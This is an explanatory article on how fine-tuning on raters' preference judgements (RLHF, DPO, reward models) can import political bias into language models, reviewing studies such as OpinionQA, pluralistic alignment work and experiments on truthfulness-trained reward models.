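# Fine-tuning language models on the judgements of particular groups of raters, and the political bias this can import

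## How raters' judgements become a model's behaviour

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text and writes by drawing from them. Developers first fit the program to an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, which is called pretraining. In post-training, they adjust the result so that it behaves as an assistant. Post-training has long relied on raters, people who label, score or compare the model's answers. Raters have political views, and users ask chatbots political questions. Whether the raters' views end up in the answers depends on how developers train the model on the raters' judgements, including several choices that look merely technical.

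### From pretraining to preference pairs

A language model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completed it with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

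OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, became the standard way of closing that gap. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, raters write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the pretrained model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Second, the fine-tuned model produces between four and nine answers to each of a larger set of prompts, and a rater ranks them. A ranking of four answers gives six preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as preferred. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which is higher for answers that raters would probably prefer. Third, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores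 the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

No team of raters could judge every answer the language model writes during training, so a reward model scores answers in their place, including answers to prompts that no rater ever saw. A pattern in a limited number of judgements can therefore affect the model's answers to many other prompts. This stage uses far less data than pretraining. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, yet raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

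RLHF is now one of several components of post-training. Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a human rater, checks answers to mathematics or coding problems. Political answers can't be checked this way, so they are shaped mostly by the first two. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about how they do it.

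The rater is not always a person. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the preference-tuning stage of OLMo 3, a model with open training data, used 125,000 pairs from a fixed heuristic and another 125,000 from a procedure in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acted as judge. Establishing whose judgement the judged pairs express then means asking who trained the judge. Lambert notes that the balance between human and machine verdicts is unknown for the latest commercial models, though professional workforces still produce the preference data for the most popular ones.

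### What a reward model learns from disagreement

Training a reward model requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, r(x, A) is the score or reward of answer A, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. Only the difference between the two scores matters, since adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Rearranging gives

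r(x, A) − r(x, B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

so the gap in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose 100 liberal and 100 conservative raters compare two answers, A and B, to a prompt about gun control. Seventy of the liberals and 30 of the conservatives prefer A. A reward model trained only on the liberals' judgements learns a reward gap between A and B of ln(0.7/0.3), or about +0.85. A model trained only on the conservatives' judgements learns a gap of about −0.85. A model trained on both groups learns a gap of 0, because exactly half of the 200 raters prefer A.

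Two hundred people choosing by coin toss would also have produced that zero, so the pooled data cannot distinguish indifference from a division along party lines. Only rater-specific labels, which record the rater's identity or group with each judgement, preserve the difference.

In practice, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each to save money, so a figure like 70% exists only across many similar comparisons, from which the network must generalise. The arithmetic describes the result training tends towards when data are plentiful and the reward model is flexible enough to fit them.

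### From scores to answers

The reinforcement-learning step does not simply chase the highest score. It maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, ordinarily the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Without the penalty the language model could wander into strange text that happens to score well, or collapse into a single answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the exact solution to this trade-off:

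π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In this formula, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y | x) is the same probability for the tuned model. The reward r(x, y) comes from the reward model. The developer sets β, a positive number that controls how strongly training penalises departures from the reference model. A smaller β lets the reward change the probabilities more. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

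Z(x) cancels when we compare the two answers about gun control, so the odds of A against B in the tuned model equal the odds in the reference model multiplied by exp(gap/β). The table shows the results for a reference model that wrote A and B equally often, counting only those two answers. The last row adds a panel of 80 liberals and 20 conservatives who judge in the same proportions as before.

| Raters | Prefer A | Reward gap | Tuned model writes A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
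|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals only | 70% | +0.85 | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| Conservatives only | 30% | −0.85 | 30% | 16% | 0.02% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80 liberals, 20 conservatives | 62% | +0.49 | 62% | 73% | 99.3% |

At β = 1 the tuned model happens to reproduce the raters' shares. As β falls below 1, the model exaggerates them, until it almost always follows a preference that only seven in ten liberals held. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow large once a language model optimises against it.

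The gap of zero in the third row leaves the odds where the reference model had them, so the tuned model is not necessarily neutral. If the reference model wrote A four times as often as B, the tuned model would too, even with a perfectly balanced panel of raters.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues observed that one can turn the formula round and express the reward through the two language models: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, r(x, y) equals β × ln[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]. That term drops out of any comparison between two answers. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization or DPO, therefore trains the language model on preference pairs directly, by minimising the average of

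−ln σ( β ln[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β ln[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns a gap into a probability. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less, with more force where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. DPO removes a network and a good deal of computation, but not the raters. In the ideal case it arrives at the same optimum as RLHF, and the liberals' +0.85 is then a property of the language model itself.

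### Where a viewpoint can enter

The most obvious way for political bias to enter is through the composition of the panel. In the last row of the table, the developer has hired more liberals than conservatives, and at β = 0.1 the tuned model writes A more than 99 times in 100, even though no rater is more partisan than in the rows above.

Raters' judgements reflect not only their own tastes but also their instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote the instructions for InstructGPT and settled difficult cases with the raters in a shared chat room, so they count themselves among the people whose preferences the model learned. They asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same person could properly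 rank the same two answers in opposite orders at the two stages. Raters also recorded whether an answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgement. The writer of the instructions can hardly avoid taking a view on where fact ends and opinion begins in an answer about abortion.

Raters are also limited, less visibly, by the answers they see. They can only choose the best of these, which usually come from language models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that speaks to their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, raters can choose the kindest, but their choices can't show that any of them wanted a religious one.

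Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using everyday prompts and answers written to reflect different values, and gave the same prompts to 21 models. In English, the models' answers matched only 41% of human preferences, and they clustered on the secular and self-expressive side. A set of four candidate answers sampled in the ordinary way included one in line with traditional values 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for four answers at once that represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Preference tuning on these more diverse sets also taught models values that tuning on ordinary samples had failed to teach. A politically balanced panel of raters may therefore help little if all the candidates it sees lean the same way.

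The developer must also aggregate the raters' differing judgements, which means using some rule to turn them into one training signal. Halpern and colleagues show that fitting a single reward to people who disagree amounts to holding a vote, even if nobody thinks of it as one.

Finally, a model's behaviour depends on what it learned before raters judged its outputs. The formula for the optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a term that depends on the reward, so an earlier lean survives unless the reward outweighs it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones in the open training sets they examined.

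Pretraining also influences the reward model, because developers ordinarily build it from a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The researchers found the same tendency across ten leading reward models, with Llama-based ones favouring words about individual achievement and Gemma-based ones favouring words about relationships. The differences were of medium size and were already present in the pretrained models. They concern values in general, not party politics, but they show that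 a reward model reflects more than its raters' judgements.

The origin of a lean therefore cannot be identified from the finished reward model alone. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with survey answers and found that all seven matched much the same demographic groups well and much the same groups badly. The best matches were people from the American South and people with less formal education, which a simple explanation based on coastal liberal raters would not predict. The comparison cannot establish which of the routes above produced this pattern.

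### Three aims when people disagree

Standard preference tuning treats disagreement as noise around a single right answer. Pluralistic alignment is training that treats disagreement as part of the target. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three things this could mean. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep access as it is.

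A model might set out all three positions in its answer, whatever their popularity, provided that each is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public regards as acceptable. Somebody has to decide which positions are reasonable, and a careless decision gives a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one.

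Alternatively, the model might follow a requested view, which is known as steerable pluralism. If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would answer consistently from that priority. Its answers must reflect the requested view faithfully. A changed answer is not enough, because a model given only the label of a group may return a stereotype of its members. Developers also have to decide which views a user may request.

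The model might instead match the population's shares, an approach called distributional pluralism. If asked many times, it would favour broad expansion in half its answers, exemptions in 30% and the present arrangement in 20%. This suits a researcher simulating a survey better than a resident who asks once, gets one answer and may never learn that the other positions exist. It also requires choosing a population, and a match at one level can hide a mismatch at another. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two probabilities is wrong about both groups but still reproduces the overall figure of 50%.

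Ordinary tuning does not directly optimise for any of the three. In the table, at β = 0.1, a model tuned on liberals' judgements almost never writes the answer that 30% of those liberals preferred. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence, from their own experiments and other people's, that standard alignment procedures make a model's answers match a population's less closely.

Personalisation means adapting answers to one user's preferences or history, and it succeeds if the answers suit that user. For example, a model might infer from past conversations that a user drives to work, and stress parking whenever car-free streets come up. This may please her without representing anyone else. It differs from steerable pluralism because she never asked for a motorist's view and may not know that she is getting one. Conversely, Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model that matches the city's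 shares exactly may still serve a particular resident badly.

### Why "unbiased" has no single meaning

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a model cannot be free of these leanings, because politics has no neutral point. The middle of the spectrum is itself a position, since "expand with exemptions" has supporters and opponents just as the other two policies do. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. The researchers conclude that developers can only approximate neutrality, and list eight ways of doing so, some of which conflict. For example, one is to answer every user alike, and another is to give each user a model that shares their outlook.

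*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different standard, under which a neutral answer wins as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue, in equal measure. The study, with 7,434 American participants and 20 contested issues, showed that this is attainable. Answers with a short paragraph for each side drew approval that differed between the sides by less than 5% on average. A refusal can fail this standard even though it favours nobody, and so can an answer that covers every view at tiresome length. Stray and colleagues also observe that researchers often score models against the midpoint of a political questionnaire or the average of an opinion survey, without arguing that either is neutral. Whether a model has a political lean therefore always depends on the test used, and a model may show a lean on a questionnaire even if the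 people who read its answers see none.

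## InstructGPT's forty raters and the test of whose opinions it held

InstructGPT is the first well-documented case of a model tuned on the judgements of a small, describable group. OpenAI published an account of its raters in 2022. A year later, researchers mostly at Stanford University compared the opinions in OpenAI's models with those of the American public, and found that the newest tuned models' opinions were closest to those of liberals, the well educated and the well-off. The evidence that the models' opinions shifted is much stronger than the evidence that the raters caused the shift.

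### Who the raters were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. It chose them partly because they agreed with its own researchers about what was sensitive. Ouyang and colleagues asked candidates to flag text that might arouse strong negative feelings, including political text, and to rank model answers by quality. On both tasks they looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements. They also had candidates write answers to delicate prompts, marked those answers out of seven, and asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech. The company could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this last question as a substitute.

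Nineteen raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves. Just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian and about a third as white. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The published results contain nothing about politics, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the panel leaned left or right.

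The raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a separate set of raters from the same vendors, without screening them or using their judgements for training. They agreed with each other slightly more often, 77.3% of the time, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Replacing some of these contractors with similar ones would apparently have changed little. But only 7.7% of the prompts in the reward model's training set asked for opinionated content, and 1.1% for a moral judgement, so the figures mostly reflect agreement about tasks such as summaries and stories, and raters who agreed on those could still disagree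 sharply about abortion.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of their raters, themselves and OpenAI's customers. The customers wrote most of the prompts, and OpenAI had admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks. The researchers did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences, and thought it impossible to train one system that suits everyone's preferences.

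### How OpinionQA scores a match

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called OpinionQA. Its 1,498 multiple-choice questions come from 15 opinion surveys that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. Pew records who gave which answer, so the researchers could work out how the public as a whole and each of 60 demographic groups had answered. They then put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

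One question asks how much a lack of regulation of major corporations contributes to economic inequality, and the possible answers are a great deal, a fair amount, not too much and not at all. The prompt labels these A to D and adds E for declining to answer. The researchers record the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next piece of text. Suppose it assigns 0.25 to A, 0.15 to B, 0.05 to C, 0.05 to D, and the remaining 0.5 to E and other text. To get the model's opinion distribution on the question, the researchers set refusals aside and divide each figure by the total for A to D, which is 0.5. The result is 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%.

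The match with a group of people is then

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work that turns one distribution into the other. Work here means the share of probability moved, multiplied by the number of places it moves along the scale. A model that answers "a fair amount" where people answer "a great deal" therefore loses less than one that answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues averaged the score over all questions, and a perfect match gives 1.

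In a hypothetical example, liberals split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over the four options, and conservatives split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Turning the model's 50–30–10–10 into the liberals' distribution means moving 10% of the probability two places, from "a great deal" to "not too much". W is therefore 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the score is 1 − 0.2/3, or 0.93. The table also gives the model's score against conservatives, and the scores for two other models.

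| Model's answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all" | Score against liberals | Score against conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The model in the last row always gives the liberals' favourite answer, yet it matches liberals worse than a model that picks at random. This is because the score depends on how well a model reproduces the disagreement within a group as well as its majority view. A model can therefore move towards liberals relative to conservatives while matching both groups less well than before.

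### What changed after tuning

OpenAI's models followed that last pattern. The original GPT-3 (davinci) matched conservatives and liberals equally well. OpenAI tuned text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, and this model matched every ideological group less well than davinci did, with a larger drop for conservatives.

| Model | Training | Conservatives | Liberals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
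| davinci | Pretraining only | 0.773 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| text-davinci-001 | Human-written demonstrations | 0.707 | 0.715 | +0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | Human-written demonstrations, on a different pretrained model | 0.748 | 0.767 | +0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 | An improved text-davinci-002 | 0.683 | 0.721 | +0.038 |
| j1-grande (AI21) | Pretraining | 0.800 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21) | Instruction tuning | 0.780 | 0.788 | +0.008 |

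Income and education show the same shift. Davinci matched Americans with family incomes below $30,000 better than those with incomes above $100,000, by 0.801 to 0.777. With text-davinci-003 the order reversed, with 0.692 for the lower-income group and 0.708 for the higher. People who had not finished high school went from the best-matched educational group to the worst. The lean varied by subject, and on religion text-davinci-003 still came closest to conservatives.

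Much of the general fall comes from a loss of variety in the answers. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Santurkar and colleagues compared its answers with what each group would say if every member gave the group's most common answer. The match was close for liberals and moderates, and the researchers describe the result as almost a caricature of those groups.

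Reinforcement learning with a small β would tend to produce such a collapse. OpenAI set β at 0.02 for InstructGPT, but text-davinci-003 was a later model and may have used a different setting.

### Whether the raters moved the model

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models resembled the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young people with degrees. The researchers declined to conclude that their test had identified the raters' opinions, because the data and raters behind OpenAI's commercial models are not public.

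Their own scores give a further reason for caution. The match with Americans aged 18 to 29 fell from 0.795 for davinci to 0.700 for text-davinci-003, while the match with those aged 65 and over fell less, from 0.770 to 0.698, so the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared. If the model had absorbed the outlook of a young panel, its match with young people should have held up better than its match with the old. A young contractor in Manila need not share the opinions of young Americans, but for the same reason, a shared level of education is weak evidence of shared opinions.

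The comparison also does not isolate the effect of preference tuning. Text-davinci-002 was built from a different pretrained model from davinci, and text-davinci-003 is a version of text-davinci-002, so some of the difference may come from pretraining. Text-davinci-002 was already closest to liberals, although OpenAI had tuned it on demonstrations without any reward model. Preference pairs therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though the raters may still have had an influence, since people wrote the demonstrations too.

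OpenAI's small pretrained model, ada, tilted slightly towards conservatives, and the tuned text-ada-001 kept almost exactly the same tilt, so OpenAI's tuning did not always shift the balance. Santurkar and colleagues judged that AI21's tuned model behaved much like the pretrained ones, and it did remain closest to moderates. In the table, however, it also moved towards liberals relative to conservatives, by 0.022, compared with 0.037 between OpenAI's davinci and text-davinci-003.

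OpenAI's instructions could have given InstructGPT a political lean regardless of what the raters thought. Under the guide for the final evaluations, an answer to the question of why Hillary Clinton went to jail should refute the premise rather than call the matter unclear, and raters should mark down biased language about particular groups. A conservative and a liberal who both followed the guide would often choose the same answer. InstructGPT also hedged even on simple questions, such as what a cannonball does to a pumpkin, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instruction to reward epistemic humility had contributed to this.

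The multiple-choice format also raises doubts about what the scores measure. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. The models tended to choose certain positions and letters, especially the letter A. Reversing the options in a question about the respondent's sex could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, appear to represent a population with far too many women. When the researchers averaged over different orders, the pretrained models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. Such a model will seem to represent whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions. Davinci's apparent resemblance to poorer and less educated Americans may therefore not reflect any opinions.

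This objection weakens the result for the original model more than the result for the tuned one. When Santurkar and colleagues repeated their test with the options shuffled, davinci matched conservatives slightly better than liberals, by 0.791 to 0.782, and text-davinci-003 matched liberals better, by 0.708 to 0.661. The relative shift was larger than in the original order, so a bias toward option A does not explain it. The tuned model did give more liberal answers on this test, but OpinionQA cannot show which part of the tuning caused this.

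### The same comparison in later models

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They compared three pretrained models, Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with their own tuned versions. Each model answered policy questions as if it were a US voter. The questions came from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. Each model answered every question five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" first, and the researchers kept its most frequent answer.

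They placed the answers on a scale using principal component analysis, which finds the single dimension along which respondents' answers differ most. On the 2022 survey, people who called themselves strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Before tuning, Qwen and Falcon scored near the centre and Llama scored −1.73. After tuning, all three scored around −2.75. Qwen had moved 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. On the 2024 survey, the shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points respectively.

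These results confirm the direction of the change that OpinionQA found, without the problem of mismatched pretrained models. But they come from only three model families, and the pretrained models' place near the centre is ambiguous, because they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, as a model with no systematic position would. The researchers dropped a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, because its pretrained version supported every policy when "support" came first and opposed every policy when "oppose" did. The other three were much steadier, with over 85% of their answers staying the same when the order changed. Tuning also made the answers more consistently partisan, to about the same degree as those of strongly partisan voters. This recalls the caricature in text-davinci-003, but the researchers kept only the most frequent answers, so their results do not show the spread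 of probabilities that OpinionQA measures.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces or greatly amplifies the political lean. Post-training combines demonstrations, preference data and company policy, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The three developers are based in Abu Dhabi, the United States and China, yet their tuned models ended up politically close to one another. One unusual panel of raters could hardly explain this, but similar instructions or shared training data might.

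Other recent work supports the direction of the finding but not always its size. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that later research confirmed a left lean but found that earlier tests had overstated it, and that small changes in a question's format can substantially shift a model's measured position. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that larger tuned models mostly fall in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire, but cautioned against treating this as a stable preference in every model.

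The format may matter even more when a model can answer at length. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to the pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from the same family as the one in the election-survey comparison. The pretrained version took sides, though not always the same one. It called abortion access a right, but called Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, a disaster. The tuned version gave the arguments on both sides or described the policy neutrally. Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may result from forcing a choice, because a model that must answer "support" or "oppose" cannot give the balanced reply it would otherwise write. That explanation would reconcile the two sets of results, but it does not explain why the forced answers of all three tuned models leaned left instead of scattering.

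## Political lean that no rater group was chosen to supply

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. Nearly all of these models scored left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones. Partisan raters are evidently not the only source of a left lean in tuned models, though the source in this case is harder to establish.

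### Reward models trained on facts

The political test, TwinViews-13k, has 13,855 pairs of statements written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as alike in style and length as the model could make them. On clean energy, for instance, the left-leaning statement is that investment will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market. A reward model leans left on this test if it gives the left-leaning statements a higher average reward.

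Fulay and colleagues first tested three public reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary preference data. All three leaned left, and the largest leaned furthest. Liberal raters could have caused the lean. The models also differ in data and training method, so size may not explain why the largest leaned furthest.

The researchers then built their own reward models from Pythia, a family of pretrained models with public pretraining data. They used versions with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each on four datasets:

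- TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw false answers from language models
- FEVER, which contains facts about people, places and other entities from Wikipedia
- SciQ, a set of science questions
- 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini wrote for the study

Each preference pair had a true answer as the preferred response and a false answer as the rejected one. The researchers repeated the training five times for each combination of model and dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements received the higher average reward.

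The lean usually grew with model size, but the training method also differed. The researchers adjusted every parameter of the smallest model and only a small set of added parameters in the two larger ones. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, similarly found that larger finished language models agreed more with left-leaning parties on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters to parties.

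### Facts, topics or style

Fulay and colleagues searched the truthfulness datasets for political content and found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the others, including 35 SciQ items about climate change. They removed this material before training, so it cannot explain the result.

The lean might also come from style. If false statements and conservative statements both contain more negations, for example, a reward model could learn to mark down negations and so penalise conservative statements by accident. The researchers tested this by training a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the machine-written truths and falsehoods, the classifier showed much the same political pattern as the reward models, so style may well explain the lean there. The classifier did not show that pattern on the other three datasets.

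The remaining possibility is that the facts themselves more often support left-wing positions. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, interprets the experiment this way. He argues that a truthful model accepts the scientific consensus on climate and vaccines, and that the people who reject it are more often on the far right. He also argues that training models to be harmless contributes to the lean, because developers' guidelines stress avoiding harm and treating people fairly, which liberals put first, and leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives also value. On this view, the lean follows from the developer's aims, whoever the raters are, and is not a defect.

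The results by topic fit the argument about facts poorly. Fulay and colleagues estimated a general gap in reward between right-leaning and left-leaning statements, and an adjustment for each topic. The figures below are the sum of the two, and a negative number means that left-leaning statements received more reward. The two columns use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

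| Topic | Reward models trained on human preferences | Reward models trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Labour unions stand out in the last column, and whether unions are a good thing is largely a question of values and interests. If scientific facts drove the lean, climate change should stand out there instead. The same models favoured the conservative side on the death penalty, which no dataset of science questions could have taught them. Climate change comes first in the other column, but those models learned from human preferences.

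A commitment to truth does not determine what a model should say about policy either, since a model can affirm that people are warming the planet without endorsing a carbon tax. In the study by Stray and colleagues, two-sided answers won similar approval from both sides, which also counts against the claim that a lean is inevitable.

The test may contribute to the result. When Fulay and colleagues had a small Gemma model classify the statements, it gave left-leaning ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but right-leaning ones only 0.65 of being conservative. Some pairs are also unevenly matched. One pairs support for equal rights for LGBTQ+ people, which many conservatives would accept, with the claim that such rights undermine traditional values. A reward model could score the milder statement higher without having a general left-leaning bias.

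Fulay and colleagues did not determine the cause, but they suggested that a model may pick up the politics of a topic during pretraining, before anyone trains it to score answers.

### What a reward model inherits

Christian and colleagues showed this kind of inheritance for values other than party politics. Reward models built on Llama preferred words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma preferred words about relationships. The underlying language models had the same preferences, both before and after instruction tuning.

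They also found a new use for the mathematics behind DPO, taking any two language models and working out which reward would turn the first into the second. For each word it is proportional, up to a constant, to

ln[π₂(word) / π₁(word)]

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the two models give the word. The researchers weighted this figure by the average of the two probabilities, so that words neither model would ever produce did not swamp the result. Among more than 85,000 words and word fragments, the reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama was highest for "Freedom". It was lowest for a formatting mark, followed by "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, and the gap tended to widen with model size.

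Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings, to see whether preference data would remove the difference. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. Further runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another source. The researchers concluded that mitigating the difference between the two families takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

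Even after that, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Two reward models from other developers, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly from each other after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also have preserved the base model's values.

These differences do not line up with left and right. Christian and colleagues also scored words for five moral concerns. On questions about the best thing in the world, Llama-based reward models favoured fairness and authority, while Gemma-based ones favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. Each family combines concerns that Hagendorff assigns to liberals with others he assigns to conservatives. The experiment shows that a base model's values can persist after training on a great deal of preference data, but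 it does not show that the left lean is one of those values.

The evidence on politics itself is weaker. Ceron and colleagues compared the positions that training documents took on eight policy issues with the models' own answers, and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 before any post-training. A correlation across eight issues cannot establish a cause, and it was weakest for Pythia, the model family that Fulay and colleagues used. Pythia's pretraining data had 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, but its correlation was only 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were invalid.

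Ceron and colleagues also found about 4.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in OLMo 3's preference data. A fixed heuristic and GPT-4.1 made the preference judgements in those data, so a developer can apparently introduce politically slanted material at this stage without hiring any raters.

### Why the stage where a lean appears may not be its source

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, come to the opposite conclusion about national loyalties. They asked the pretrained and tuned versions of seven models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in disputes such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft. Six of the seven pretrained models were close to neutral. After tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, tuning moved the answers against China if the developer was Western and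 towards China if the developer was Chinese.

Despite the title, the experiment provides little evidence about humans in particular, because it cannot separate the effect of raters from that of the rest of post-training. The comparison by Aldahoul and colleagues has the same limitation. Bladon and Bent also concede that pretrained models may have biases that a forced choice does not reveal.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) had models write policy recommendations and used another model to classify their political lean. The pretrained models' recommendations already leaned left, though generally less than those of the chat models.

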